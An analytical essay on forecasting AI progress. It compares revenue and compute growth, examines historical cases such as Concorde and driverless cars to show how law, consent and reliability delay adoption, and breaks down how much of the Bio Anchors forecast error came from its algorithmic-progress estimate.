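Epoch AI (2025) found that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.2-fold a year to reach $13 billion in August 2025. Extending that trend gives about $56 billion for the end of November 2026, so after two flat months revenue was only about 10 percent below it. If revenue stayed at $50 billion for another year, the trend line would be more than three times too high. Two months of data are too few to tell a pause from saturation, just as the ceiling couldn't be identified at year 4 in the logistic example.

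One company's sales are also a poor measure of demand for AI, because customers who switch to a competitor still want AI. Forlini reports that early users disliked OpenAI's latest model and that Google's was taking market share, while Anthropic had gained many business customers. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Evidence of saturation would have to show total spending on AI slowing while the systems kept improving.

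Capital spending far exceeds generative AI revenue. At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry's yearly revenue in June. The planned investment is about 2 percent of American GDP, more than twice Apollo's peak share. This doesn't break Cotra's ceiling, because each training run uses only a small part of the investment.

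### From revenue to compute

Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. You and Bye describe this loop, and a simple calculation shows how it would change if demand leveled off.

Suppose developers always spend the same share of revenue on compute, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as in Bio Anchors. If revenue triples every year, compute grows fourfold a year. If revenue growth slows to 30 percent a year, compute grows only 1.7-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns, with the values used earlier, the time horizon would double every 18 months instead of every 7 months.

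Developers don't have to spend a constant share of revenue, however. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. A source told her that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Large technology companies can also pay for data centres out of profits from advertising and online shopping. A fall in revenue growth might therefore take years to slow the growth of compute.

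Demand that levels off could also have a faster effect, through investors' expectations. Lenders and investors who finance data centres care about sales several years ahead, so they may pull back at the first sign of a plateau, even if that sign proves false. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion in December even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation, and Forlini suggests that slower revenue growth may be one reason.

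The airline case suggests that AI progress might speed up for a year or two after demand levels off. Companies order chips and data centres long before they need them, so if demand disappoints, they have too much compute and its price falls. Customers would then use more AI, and developers could rent cheap compute for research. Progress would slow later, when companies cut their orders.

### New uses and diminishing returns

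You and Bye give one reason to expect continued growth. A long rise in revenue can consist of several S-curves stacked on top of each other. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The next surge came when coding agents became good enough for everyday work, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If each step in capability opens a new market, revenue can keep growing even though each market fills up.

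In the logistic example, suppose a second market opens in year 5, also starting at 1 and growing at 0.5, but with a ceiling of 1,000. The first market never passes 100, but together they reach 174 in year 14 and 744 in year 20. Fitting one curve to the first market would miss most of the later growth, while extrapolating the total's growth would assume that a third market opens after the second fills up.

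Lower prices can open markets too. Whether they raise revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent:

use ∝ price^(−ε), so revenue ∝ price^(1 − ε)

If the price of a task falls tenfold and the elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.3, people buy 20 times as many tasks and revenue doubles. If ε is 0.7, they buy 5 times as many and revenue halves. AI use can therefore grow rapidly enough to push up electricity demand while revenue levels off. Weil expects cheaper and better technology to attract new users and heavier use at first, and further improvements to bring smaller and smaller gains.

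The strongest reason to expect a slowdown resembles the problem with Starr's share of electricity. You and Bye calculate that if leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows before then or AI makes the economy much larger.

One can look for a nearer ceiling by counting, as the Californians did:

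AI revenue = wages for the work × share of it that AI does × price of AI relative to wages

Davidson estimates that 20 percent of the world's cognitive work costs about $10 trillion a year in wages. If AI did all of that work at a tenth of the cost, the AI industry would earn $1 trillion a year from it. That is nearly six times the industry's revenue in June 2026, and revenue that tripled every year would reach it in about 19 months. The one-tenth price is invented, and competition could push the price lower. The estimate also leaves out work that nobody pays for today, just as a count of Californian appliances would have missed home computers.

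So AI revenue can still grow a lot, but at recent growth rates it would soon reach its ceiling. To grow further, AI would have to take over more kinds of work, so the ceiling depends on how capable AI is. For some uses, extra capability is worth little. A system that already translates routine emails well can't earn much more by translating them slightly better. For other uses, such as designing a drug, a system may become valuable only once it is very good.

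| Model | Spending on AI | Demand for what AI produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Fixed, with a ceiling at 1 percent of GDP | Absent |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Growth of human investment fixed, with a higher ceiling | Limited by tasks AI can't do; new uses absent |
| GATE | Responsive to expected returns | Responsive for the economy as a whole; separate products and new uses absent |
| AI Futures Model | Fixed path for compute | Revenue responsive to capability, with a slowdown set by judgement |
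| Whitfill and colleagues' model | Fixed, from OpenAI's projections | Absent |

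## Law, public consent and reliability

Engineers can build a product that customers want, and its sales forecast can still fail. A government may ban the product, neighbours may object to the noise, or it may break down in rare situations that people won't tolerate. Wide use requires several conditions to hold at once, so it starts only when the last of them is met:

date of wide use = latest of (works, affordable, legal, accepted, reliable enough)

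Suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of working by 2040, a 70 percent chance of being affordable by then if it works, and a 70 percent chance of being legal if it works and is affordable. The chance of wide use by 2040 is 34 percent. If the other dates are right, leaving out a condition can only make a forecast too early.

The conditions also affect one another. For example, new safety rules made American nuclear plants more expensive, and a government may relax its noise laws if aircraft become quieter.

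### Supersonic airliners

At an airline industry conference in 1967, forecasters predicted that airlines would buy 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. According to FlightGlobal, the British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250 Concordes. Boeing was so sure supersonic travel would succeed that it expected its new 747 to end up carrying cargo, and made the plane wide enough for two freight containers side by side.

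Fourteen Concordes entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers only briefly, and the American project never produced an aircraft. But Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so a forecast that such an aircraft would exist by 1980 would have been right.

The American market forecast rose over time from between 25 and 125 aircraft to more than 800 in studies for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the American project, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980) by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Two other FAA-sponsored studies had found no direct economic case for the project.

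An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. The FAA's 1963 specification set a limit on the boom, but the market estimates still included supersonic flights over land. When the FAA tested booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27 percent of residents said they could not accept regular booms. Boeing concluded that its aircraft would have to fly slower than sound over land, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates.

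Losing a third of the trips would have cut a market of 800 aircraft to roughly 530. Estimates for Concorde ranged from 100 to 500 aircraft, so the same loss would have left at least 67. The sonic boom therefore explains only part of the forecast error.

Fuel explains more of Concorde's failure to sell. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that Concorde burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a 747. Suppose the fuel for a seat on a 747 costs $20, so that the fuel for a Concorde seat costs $70. If fuel prices triple, the 747 seat costs $40 more and the Concorde seat $140 more. Airlines held options on 74 Concordes when the plane first flew in 1969, but after the oil crisis only the British and French state airlines exercised theirs.

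Fares then limited the number of passengers. A return Concorde ticket between London and New York cost $12,000 or more and saved about seven hours. If an ordinary business-class ticket cost $6,000, Concorde made sense only for someone who valued an hour at more than $850. In the early years, its flights were slightly less than half full on average, even with so few aircraft in service.

High running costs were predictable from an early British estimate, which put the cost of a flight from New York to London in a slower design at five times that of existing jets. Forecasters who expected this gap to close included running costs but misjudged them. Others omitted variables by assuming that fuel would stay cheap and that supersonic flights over land would be allowed.

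Congress stopped funding the American supersonic aircraft in March 1971, by votes of 217 to 203 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. The oil embargo and the FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land both came in 1973, so neither can have caused the cancellation, although people already expected restrictions on the sonic boom. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise, and many feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. By 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment considered the environmental and health fears overblown. Even a forecaster who understood the atmosphere perfectly would also have had to predict what the public and Congress would believe about it.

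The ban may now be ending. A June 2025 executive order required the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency published its proposal in July 2026, seven months after that deadline. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let airlines fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fourteenth of what the 1963 specification allowed in cruise.

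Aircraft could meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Under those conditions, the warmer air below bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. The order also requires final noise standards by June 2027, and the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) mentions plans for another rule. The proposal would remove one obstacle, but supersonic aircraft would still burn more fuel than subsonic ones.

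### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2020, many companies gave dates for driverless cars.

| Company and year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Its driverless-car partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in driverless cars by 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in 2022, programme ended in 2024 |
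| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars for a million rides a day within about two years of a 2020 start | About 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service from 2025 |

These companies were trying to attract investors and customers, so their promises are not a fair sample of what independent experts expected. But the technology wasn't very late. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Someone who forecast that such a service would exist by 2020 would have been right, but the forecast of a million robotaxis was far off.

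The main technical difficulty was rare situations, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. There are so many kinds that a car keeps encountering new ones. Suppose the rate of new situations is inversely proportional to the square root of the total distance a company's cars have driven. If the cars encounter one every 1,000 miles after a million miles of driving, they will need 10 billion miles to get down to one every 100,000 miles. Engineers can reduce the driving needed by using simulations, but only for situations they think of.

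Proving that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse, a company needs about 270 million miles without a death:

e^(−1.1 × 10^(−8) × miles) = 0.05, so miles ≈ 270 million

Waymo did not reach 271.3 million total driverless miles until June 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner.

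Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the direction of this result, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

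Both comparisons are complicated. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not the distance their cars drive, and that the crash reports differ from those for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from earlier driving may be of little use in judging today's cars.

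By late 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. But on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and in another incident a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo says there were no collisions and nobody was hurt.

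Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still carry passengers on city streets. This was the second such pause of 2026, after similar incidents in May, and California said that its corrections since then had not solved the problem.

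California's regulator objected to one kind of mistake that Waymo's cars kept making, and its decision did not depend on whether the cars crash less on average. Because the cars share software, one weakness can take the whole fleet off freeways, whereas other drivers can stay on the road when one person drives into a construction zone. A forecaster who predicted the crash rate correctly could still have been wrong about the number of freeway rides.

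Public tolerance may be even harder to predict. Reimer expects people to demand that robotaxis be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as the service expands. Permission to operate can also disappear quickly. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise unit dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month.

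### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use

A capability forecast gives the date when an AI system will be able to do something, and a forecast of use gives the date when people will rely on it to do that. "An AI will diagnose skin cancer as well as a dermatologist by 2028" is a capability forecast. "AI will make most skin cancer diagnoses by 2028" is a forecast of use, and a law requiring a doctor to make every diagnosis could make it wrong without affecting the first.

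| Obstacle | Can it falsify a capability forecast? | Can it falsify a forecast of use? |
|---|---|---|
| A law against using AI for a task | No, except through lost revenue | Yes |
| Customers or the public refuse it | No, except through lost revenue | Yes |
| Rare failures | Only if the forecast requires high reliability | Yes |
| Limits on data centres or training | Yes | Yes |

Banning one use of AI would have little effect on developers' compute budgets, but refusal to accept AI across many industries could slow the next generation of systems.

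The forecast date depends heavily on how reliable an AI must be. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours and an 80 percent time horizon of 8 hours. On the curve that METR fits to its results, its 99 percent time horizon is only about 12 minutes. The curve may not hold at such high success rates, because even a few badly designed test tasks would distort the result. But the example shows that an AI that completes week-long projects half the time might still be unfit to work unsupervised where one failure in a hundred is too many.

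### Limits on data centres and on AI development

Local opposition to data centres can directly affect capability by restricting the supply of compute. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a count of 41 measures in 10 states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

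The votes are weak evidence about the country as a whole, since towns with strong opposition are more likely to hold one. Developers can also build elsewhere. If they lose a fraction x of their planned compute once and growth then continues as before, the delay is

delay in years = log(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year, losing a tenth of the planned amount causes a delay of about four weeks, and losing half causes a delay of six months. Local bans would matter much more if they spread enough to lower the growth rate, because the delay would then increase every year.

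AI companies have also proposed slowing themselves down. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposed measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a text. Better models have lower perplexity.

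Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If so, the limit might change how developers use their compute more than it slows them down.

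The law could also obstruct a slowdown. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The companies have made proposals but have not yet agreed on any limits.

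The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow development substantially, a later date won't show that the forecast was wrong. To get the overall chance, a reader has to add the missing case:

P(by 2027) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2027 if none) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2027 if there is one)

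Suppose the forecast gives a 70 percent chance without a slowdown. If the reader thinks a slowdown has a 30 percent chance of happening and would reduce that chance to 10 percent, the overall chance is 52 percent.

The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar conditional forecast in 1980. Its *Summary of Findings* estimates that a new supersonic airliner could sell about 400 aircraft by 2010 if manufacturers could make it profitable and environmentally acceptable, and names fuel and airport noise as the main uncertainties. Because the estimate was conditional, it didn't fail when nobody built the aircraft, but anyone who read it as a plain sales forecast would have been badly misled.

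### How quickly people will adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Faster invention doesn't speed up adoption much, because workers have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and laws have to change.

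Electric motors are one precedent. Factories gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades after the first power stations opened, when owners rearranged whole factories around small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but the tool missed two thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

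Adoption has been fast where mistakes are easy to correct, as the surge in revenue from coding agents shows. Programmers can test an agent's code before using it. A hospital can't undo a missed case of sepsis, so rapid growth in coding is compatible with slow adoption in medicine. That growth does count against the idea that organisations always need decades to change.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies could use AI to speed up their own research long before hospitals or courts change how they work. When Anthropic uses Claude for its own research, the same company builds the system, decides whether it is good enough and benefits from the result. It needs no licence for most of this work and no public approval. Staff can start using a new model within days, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and compute.

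Some of the obstacles still apply. OpenAI's agents fail at many research tasks, which limits the work researchers can hand over to them. AI companies also need data centres, which towns can refuse to approve. And some skills may depend on real-world experience. Waymo's cars kept making mistakes in real construction zones after years of testing, and an AI company could find similar gaps in its systems' skills when they start managing factories or treating patients.

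So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy while the AI Futures Project is right about AI research. They disagree more directly about what happens next. A superhuman AI researcher might speed up adoption by designing more reliable systems and products that fit existing laws, but it could not finish a five-year medical trial in one year or change how a town votes.

| Model | Law and consent limiting compute | Delay between capability and use | Reliability |
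|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Absent | Outside the forecast | Absent |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Absent | Absent | Only through the requirement that automation be profitable |
| GATE | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | Absent, with dates conditional on no substantial slowdown | Mostly outside the forecast | Fixed by the success rate behind the time horizon |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model | Absent | Outside the forecast | Fixed at a 50 or 80 percent success rate |

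"Outside the forecast" is not a criticism of a model that predicts only capability. The omission is most serious in GATE, because its output includes economic growth, which depends on people using AI. A user can represent limits on data centres by lowering the growth of compute, as with scarce electricity. But this is a poor way to represent a ban on use, which can leave capability almost unchanged.

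## How much of the Bio Anchors error came from an omission

Leaving out law, public consent or reliability can only make a forecast of widespread use too early. The Bio Anchors forecast seems too late, since its median of about 2050 is later than most forecasters now expect. Nobody can measure the error in that date yet, because no AI has raised world economic growth to near 30 percent a year. But the model also includes growth rates for its inputs, and we can already compare those with what happened.

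### Expected and actual growth

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra and Davidson's forecasts with actual growth, using a 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model that draws on Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithmic progress to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and it made training 3.0 times as efficient. Dividing the growth in effective compute by the growth in efficiency shows that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, and it grew about 3.6-fold.

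Physical compute has three parts in this comparison: spending on chips and data centres, FLOP per dollar, and the length of training runs. Astral Codex Ten says the forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but that neither model included the length of training runs.

The 2025 update itself reports a wider gap, 2.5-fold against 12-fold. The table sets out the different versions, all as yearly multiples.

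| Version | Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, paths after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Takeoff Speeds model, original settings | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Expected, according to Astral Codex Ten | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Actual, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Actual, according to the 2025 update | 4 to 5 | 3 | 12 |

The 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's model. In those settings, world output grows by 3 percent a year, the share of it that goes to chips by 19 percent, and the share of chips used for training by 55 percent. Together, these increases make training budgets grow 1.9-fold a year, and better chips and algorithms account for the rest.

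The higher figure of 3.6 may be an average that includes the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to jump. She projected that training runs would grow from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 9 × 10^27 in 2030, or 3.1-fold a year. Including algorithmic progress, the growth is 3.9-fold a year.

The actual figures differ less. The update uses Epoch AI's headline growth rate for physical compute, four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's separate growth rates for spending (2.6-fold) and FLOP per dollar (1.35-fold) multiply to about 3.5-fold.

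### What each input contributed

The middle of Cotra's combined distribution is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to cross that distance is

years = 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth of effective compute)

| Rates used | Yearly growth | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
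| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting both removes about ten years of error. Algorithmic progress accounts for 8.5 of those years if corrected first and about 6 if corrected second, or between three fifths and six sevenths of the error.

This is an illustration, not a rerun of the model. Bio Anchors limits both spending and algorithmic progress. At 3.0-fold a year, algorithms would reach the Short Horizon hypothesis's 100-fold limit in a little over four years, so someone who entered the correct rate would also have to raise the limit to get the full effect. If the 3.0-fold rate is right, algorithms had already passed that limit by 2025, much as solar panels became cheaper than modellers' cost floors allowed.

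The size of the largest training run gives a separate check. Cotra's paths implied a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the largest real runs were close to that. At her rate, algorithms would have improved about 3-fold over the five years to 2025, but at 3.0-fold a year they improved 243-fold. So nearly all of the error in effective compute by 2025, a factor of almost 80, came from algorithms.

Spending could account for more of the error from now on. In Bio Anchors, the largest training budget grows only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures cover all of each company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, so they don't show how fast budgets for single training runs are growing. But if training budgets grow even half as fast, Cotra's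 spending path will soon be too low. That error would come partly from an omission, because the path doesn't respond to what AI earns.

### Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers

Cotra wrote in Bio Anchors that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed halved about every 16 months over the period, a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

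She had two other pieces of evidence. On fixed hardware, commercial software had halved its solving time for a standard set of optimisation problems about every 13 months for 21 years. A 2013 review of six fields of computing also seemed consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra chose a halving time of three to three and a half years, at or beyond the slow end of this evidence. One reason was that researchers can optimise their methods directly for a narrow test with a clear score, but could not do so for a transformative model that didn't exist. She also thought that halving the compute needed to train such a model might require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust towards a shorter halving time.

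If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, crossing the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four of the 8.5 years that come from algorithmic progress. The rest come from the difference between 1.7, the rate for image recognition, and 3.0.

Astral Codex Ten attributes that difference to task difficulty. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, unlike building the world's best language model, which is always hard.

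At the time, the blogger nostalgebraist criticised the reliance on a single paper about image classifiers, though mainly as an aside to an argument about chip prices.

### Wrong value or omitted variable

The evidence doesn't suggest that algorithmic progress sped up after 2020, which one could have blamed on an omitted variable. A 2024 study estimated that language models became 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023, and most of those years came before Bio Anchors. The rate was probably already near 3 when Cotra wrote, but nobody had measured it for language models. The error was therefore a wrong value, and with the data she had, Cotra could have avoided only the part that came from her own adjustment.

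*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a reason to call it an omission after all. The paper tests the assumption, built into effective compute, that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs.

The researchers began with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold total in the 2024 study.

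The group then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold for weak models to 29-fold for better ones. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale.

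So part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from running a few good methods on more compute. In one of the group's examples, modern transformers improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs while compute grows 4.1-fold. That is roughly equivalent to

gain ∝ C^0.35

because 4.1^0.35 is about 1.63. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models show a constant twofold advantage and no progress at all. A measured rate therefore means little unless one knows which older method it uses for comparison.

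If this is right, algorithmic progress responds to compute, and Bio Anchors wrongly treats it as fixed. But by Hendry and Mizon's result, an omission causes error only to the extent that the omitted quantity departs from its expected path. Physical compute grew about 1.3 times as fast as expected, so adding this response to Bio Anchors would have multiplied algorithmic progress by only 1.3^0.35, or about 1.1. That would have raised it from 1.3 to about 1.4, still far below 3.0.

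Scale matters more for interpreting the evidence. Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards a fixed, modest level of performance, where gains that depend on scale hardly show up. A forecaster who knew this would have adjusted their rate upwards, not downwards. Cotra's number was wrong largely because the study it was based on left out a variable.

Davidson's model is further evidence that most of the error came from the wrong value rather than the omission. It makes algorithmic progress depend on research effort, yet its original settings produced almost the same low rate as Bio Anchors. Software improves each year by the growth factor of research inputs raised to the power 1.25. To match the observed improvement of about threefold a year, the 2025 update raised the growth of those inputs from 18 to 140 percent a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). The new figure was fitted to the observed progress,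 not measured from research inputs.

The length of training runs is a better candidate for an omission. A company that trains for 90 days instead of 30 on the same chips gets three times as many FLOP. If the forecasts of spending and chip prices were nearly right, longer runs could explain most of the error in physical compute, which is about a quarter of the total error on a logarithmic scale. But Cotra's budget covers a whole training run, and a longer run costs more, so one could instead count the same error as an underestimate of spending.

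Bio Anchors also leaves out AI's own contribution to research, but this can't explain much of its error in forecasting growth up to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI's self-improvement had barely begun to have effects by February 2026. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic later that year suggests this omission will matter more for the years ahead.

### How certain the actual rate is

The split between algorithms and physical compute depends on the disputed figure of 3.0. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.1, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years instead of 12, and algorithmic progress accounts for about two thirds of the error in growth instead of three quarters. Their experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The results also cover only the period before reasoning models and leave out better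 training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the group missed other improvements, worth perhaps another factor of two.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, looked at models that reached an existing level of ability with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends heavily on a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Later models could then match them with much less compute, without any unusual progress in the best methods.

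Catching up also differs from the task in Bio Anchors, which depends on the rate for an ability that no AI has yet reached. Developers can copy a capable model's methods or train on its answers only after someone has built it. The two estimates between 2 and 3 are therefore more relevant, and both are well above Cotra's.

### Single values and distributions

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a criticism of Bio Anchors that doesn't depend on knowing the right rate. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values, instead of distributions that change over time, for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, based on two more years of data.

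If Cotra had used a distribution with equal chances for yearly rates of 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0, and kept the expected growth in physical compute, crossing the twelve orders of magnitude would take 22, 18 or 13 years. The middle figure is still too slow, but the model would have given a one in three chance to something close to the corrected result. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

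The rate is already in the model, so uncertainty about it isn't an omitted variable. Hobbhahn's point about change over time comes closer, because a rate that can change has causes. A distribution allows for those causes even if the forecaster doesn't know what they are.

### The updated Takeoff Speeds model

The 2025 update moved the Takeoff Speeds model's date for full economic automation from about 2040 to about 2030. (The 2040 date comes from the model's default settings, while Davidson's own median for AGI is 2043.) Astral Codex Ten attributes the new date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those were one of two changes in the update and didn't move the date all the way to 2030 on their own.

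| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios with both changes | 2030 |

The scenarios range from 2026 to 2035. Most of them assume that growth in compute and algorithms will slow, which is why the average is later than the model's result of late 2028.

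The new automation estimate changes the date by lowering the compute requirement. The update assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and were equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from 2.5 percent, full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original settings.

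The growth rates are based on records of chips, budgets and test results. The 2.5 percent is a judgement, supported by tests in which AI systems did as well as human researchers given a few hours for the same task. The update gives a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent and says the figure is hard to ground in data. Correcting the growth rates therefore shifts the forecast by five or six years on its own, and the further move to 2030 depends on a guess about how useful AI already was.

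Both changes replace numbers that were already in the model, so none of the ten years comes from adding a variable.

### Whether anyone can score the requirement yet

The compute requirement is the other half of the forecast, and its true value is still unknown. A tenfold error in it shifts the date by only 1.8 years at the growth rate that Cotra and Davidson expected, and by about one year at the actual rate.

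Cotra's reasoning about the requirement may also contain an omission. To judge how far AI falls short of the brain, she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The comparison suggested that human designs are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, although she settled on only a factor of ten. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020, so they would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

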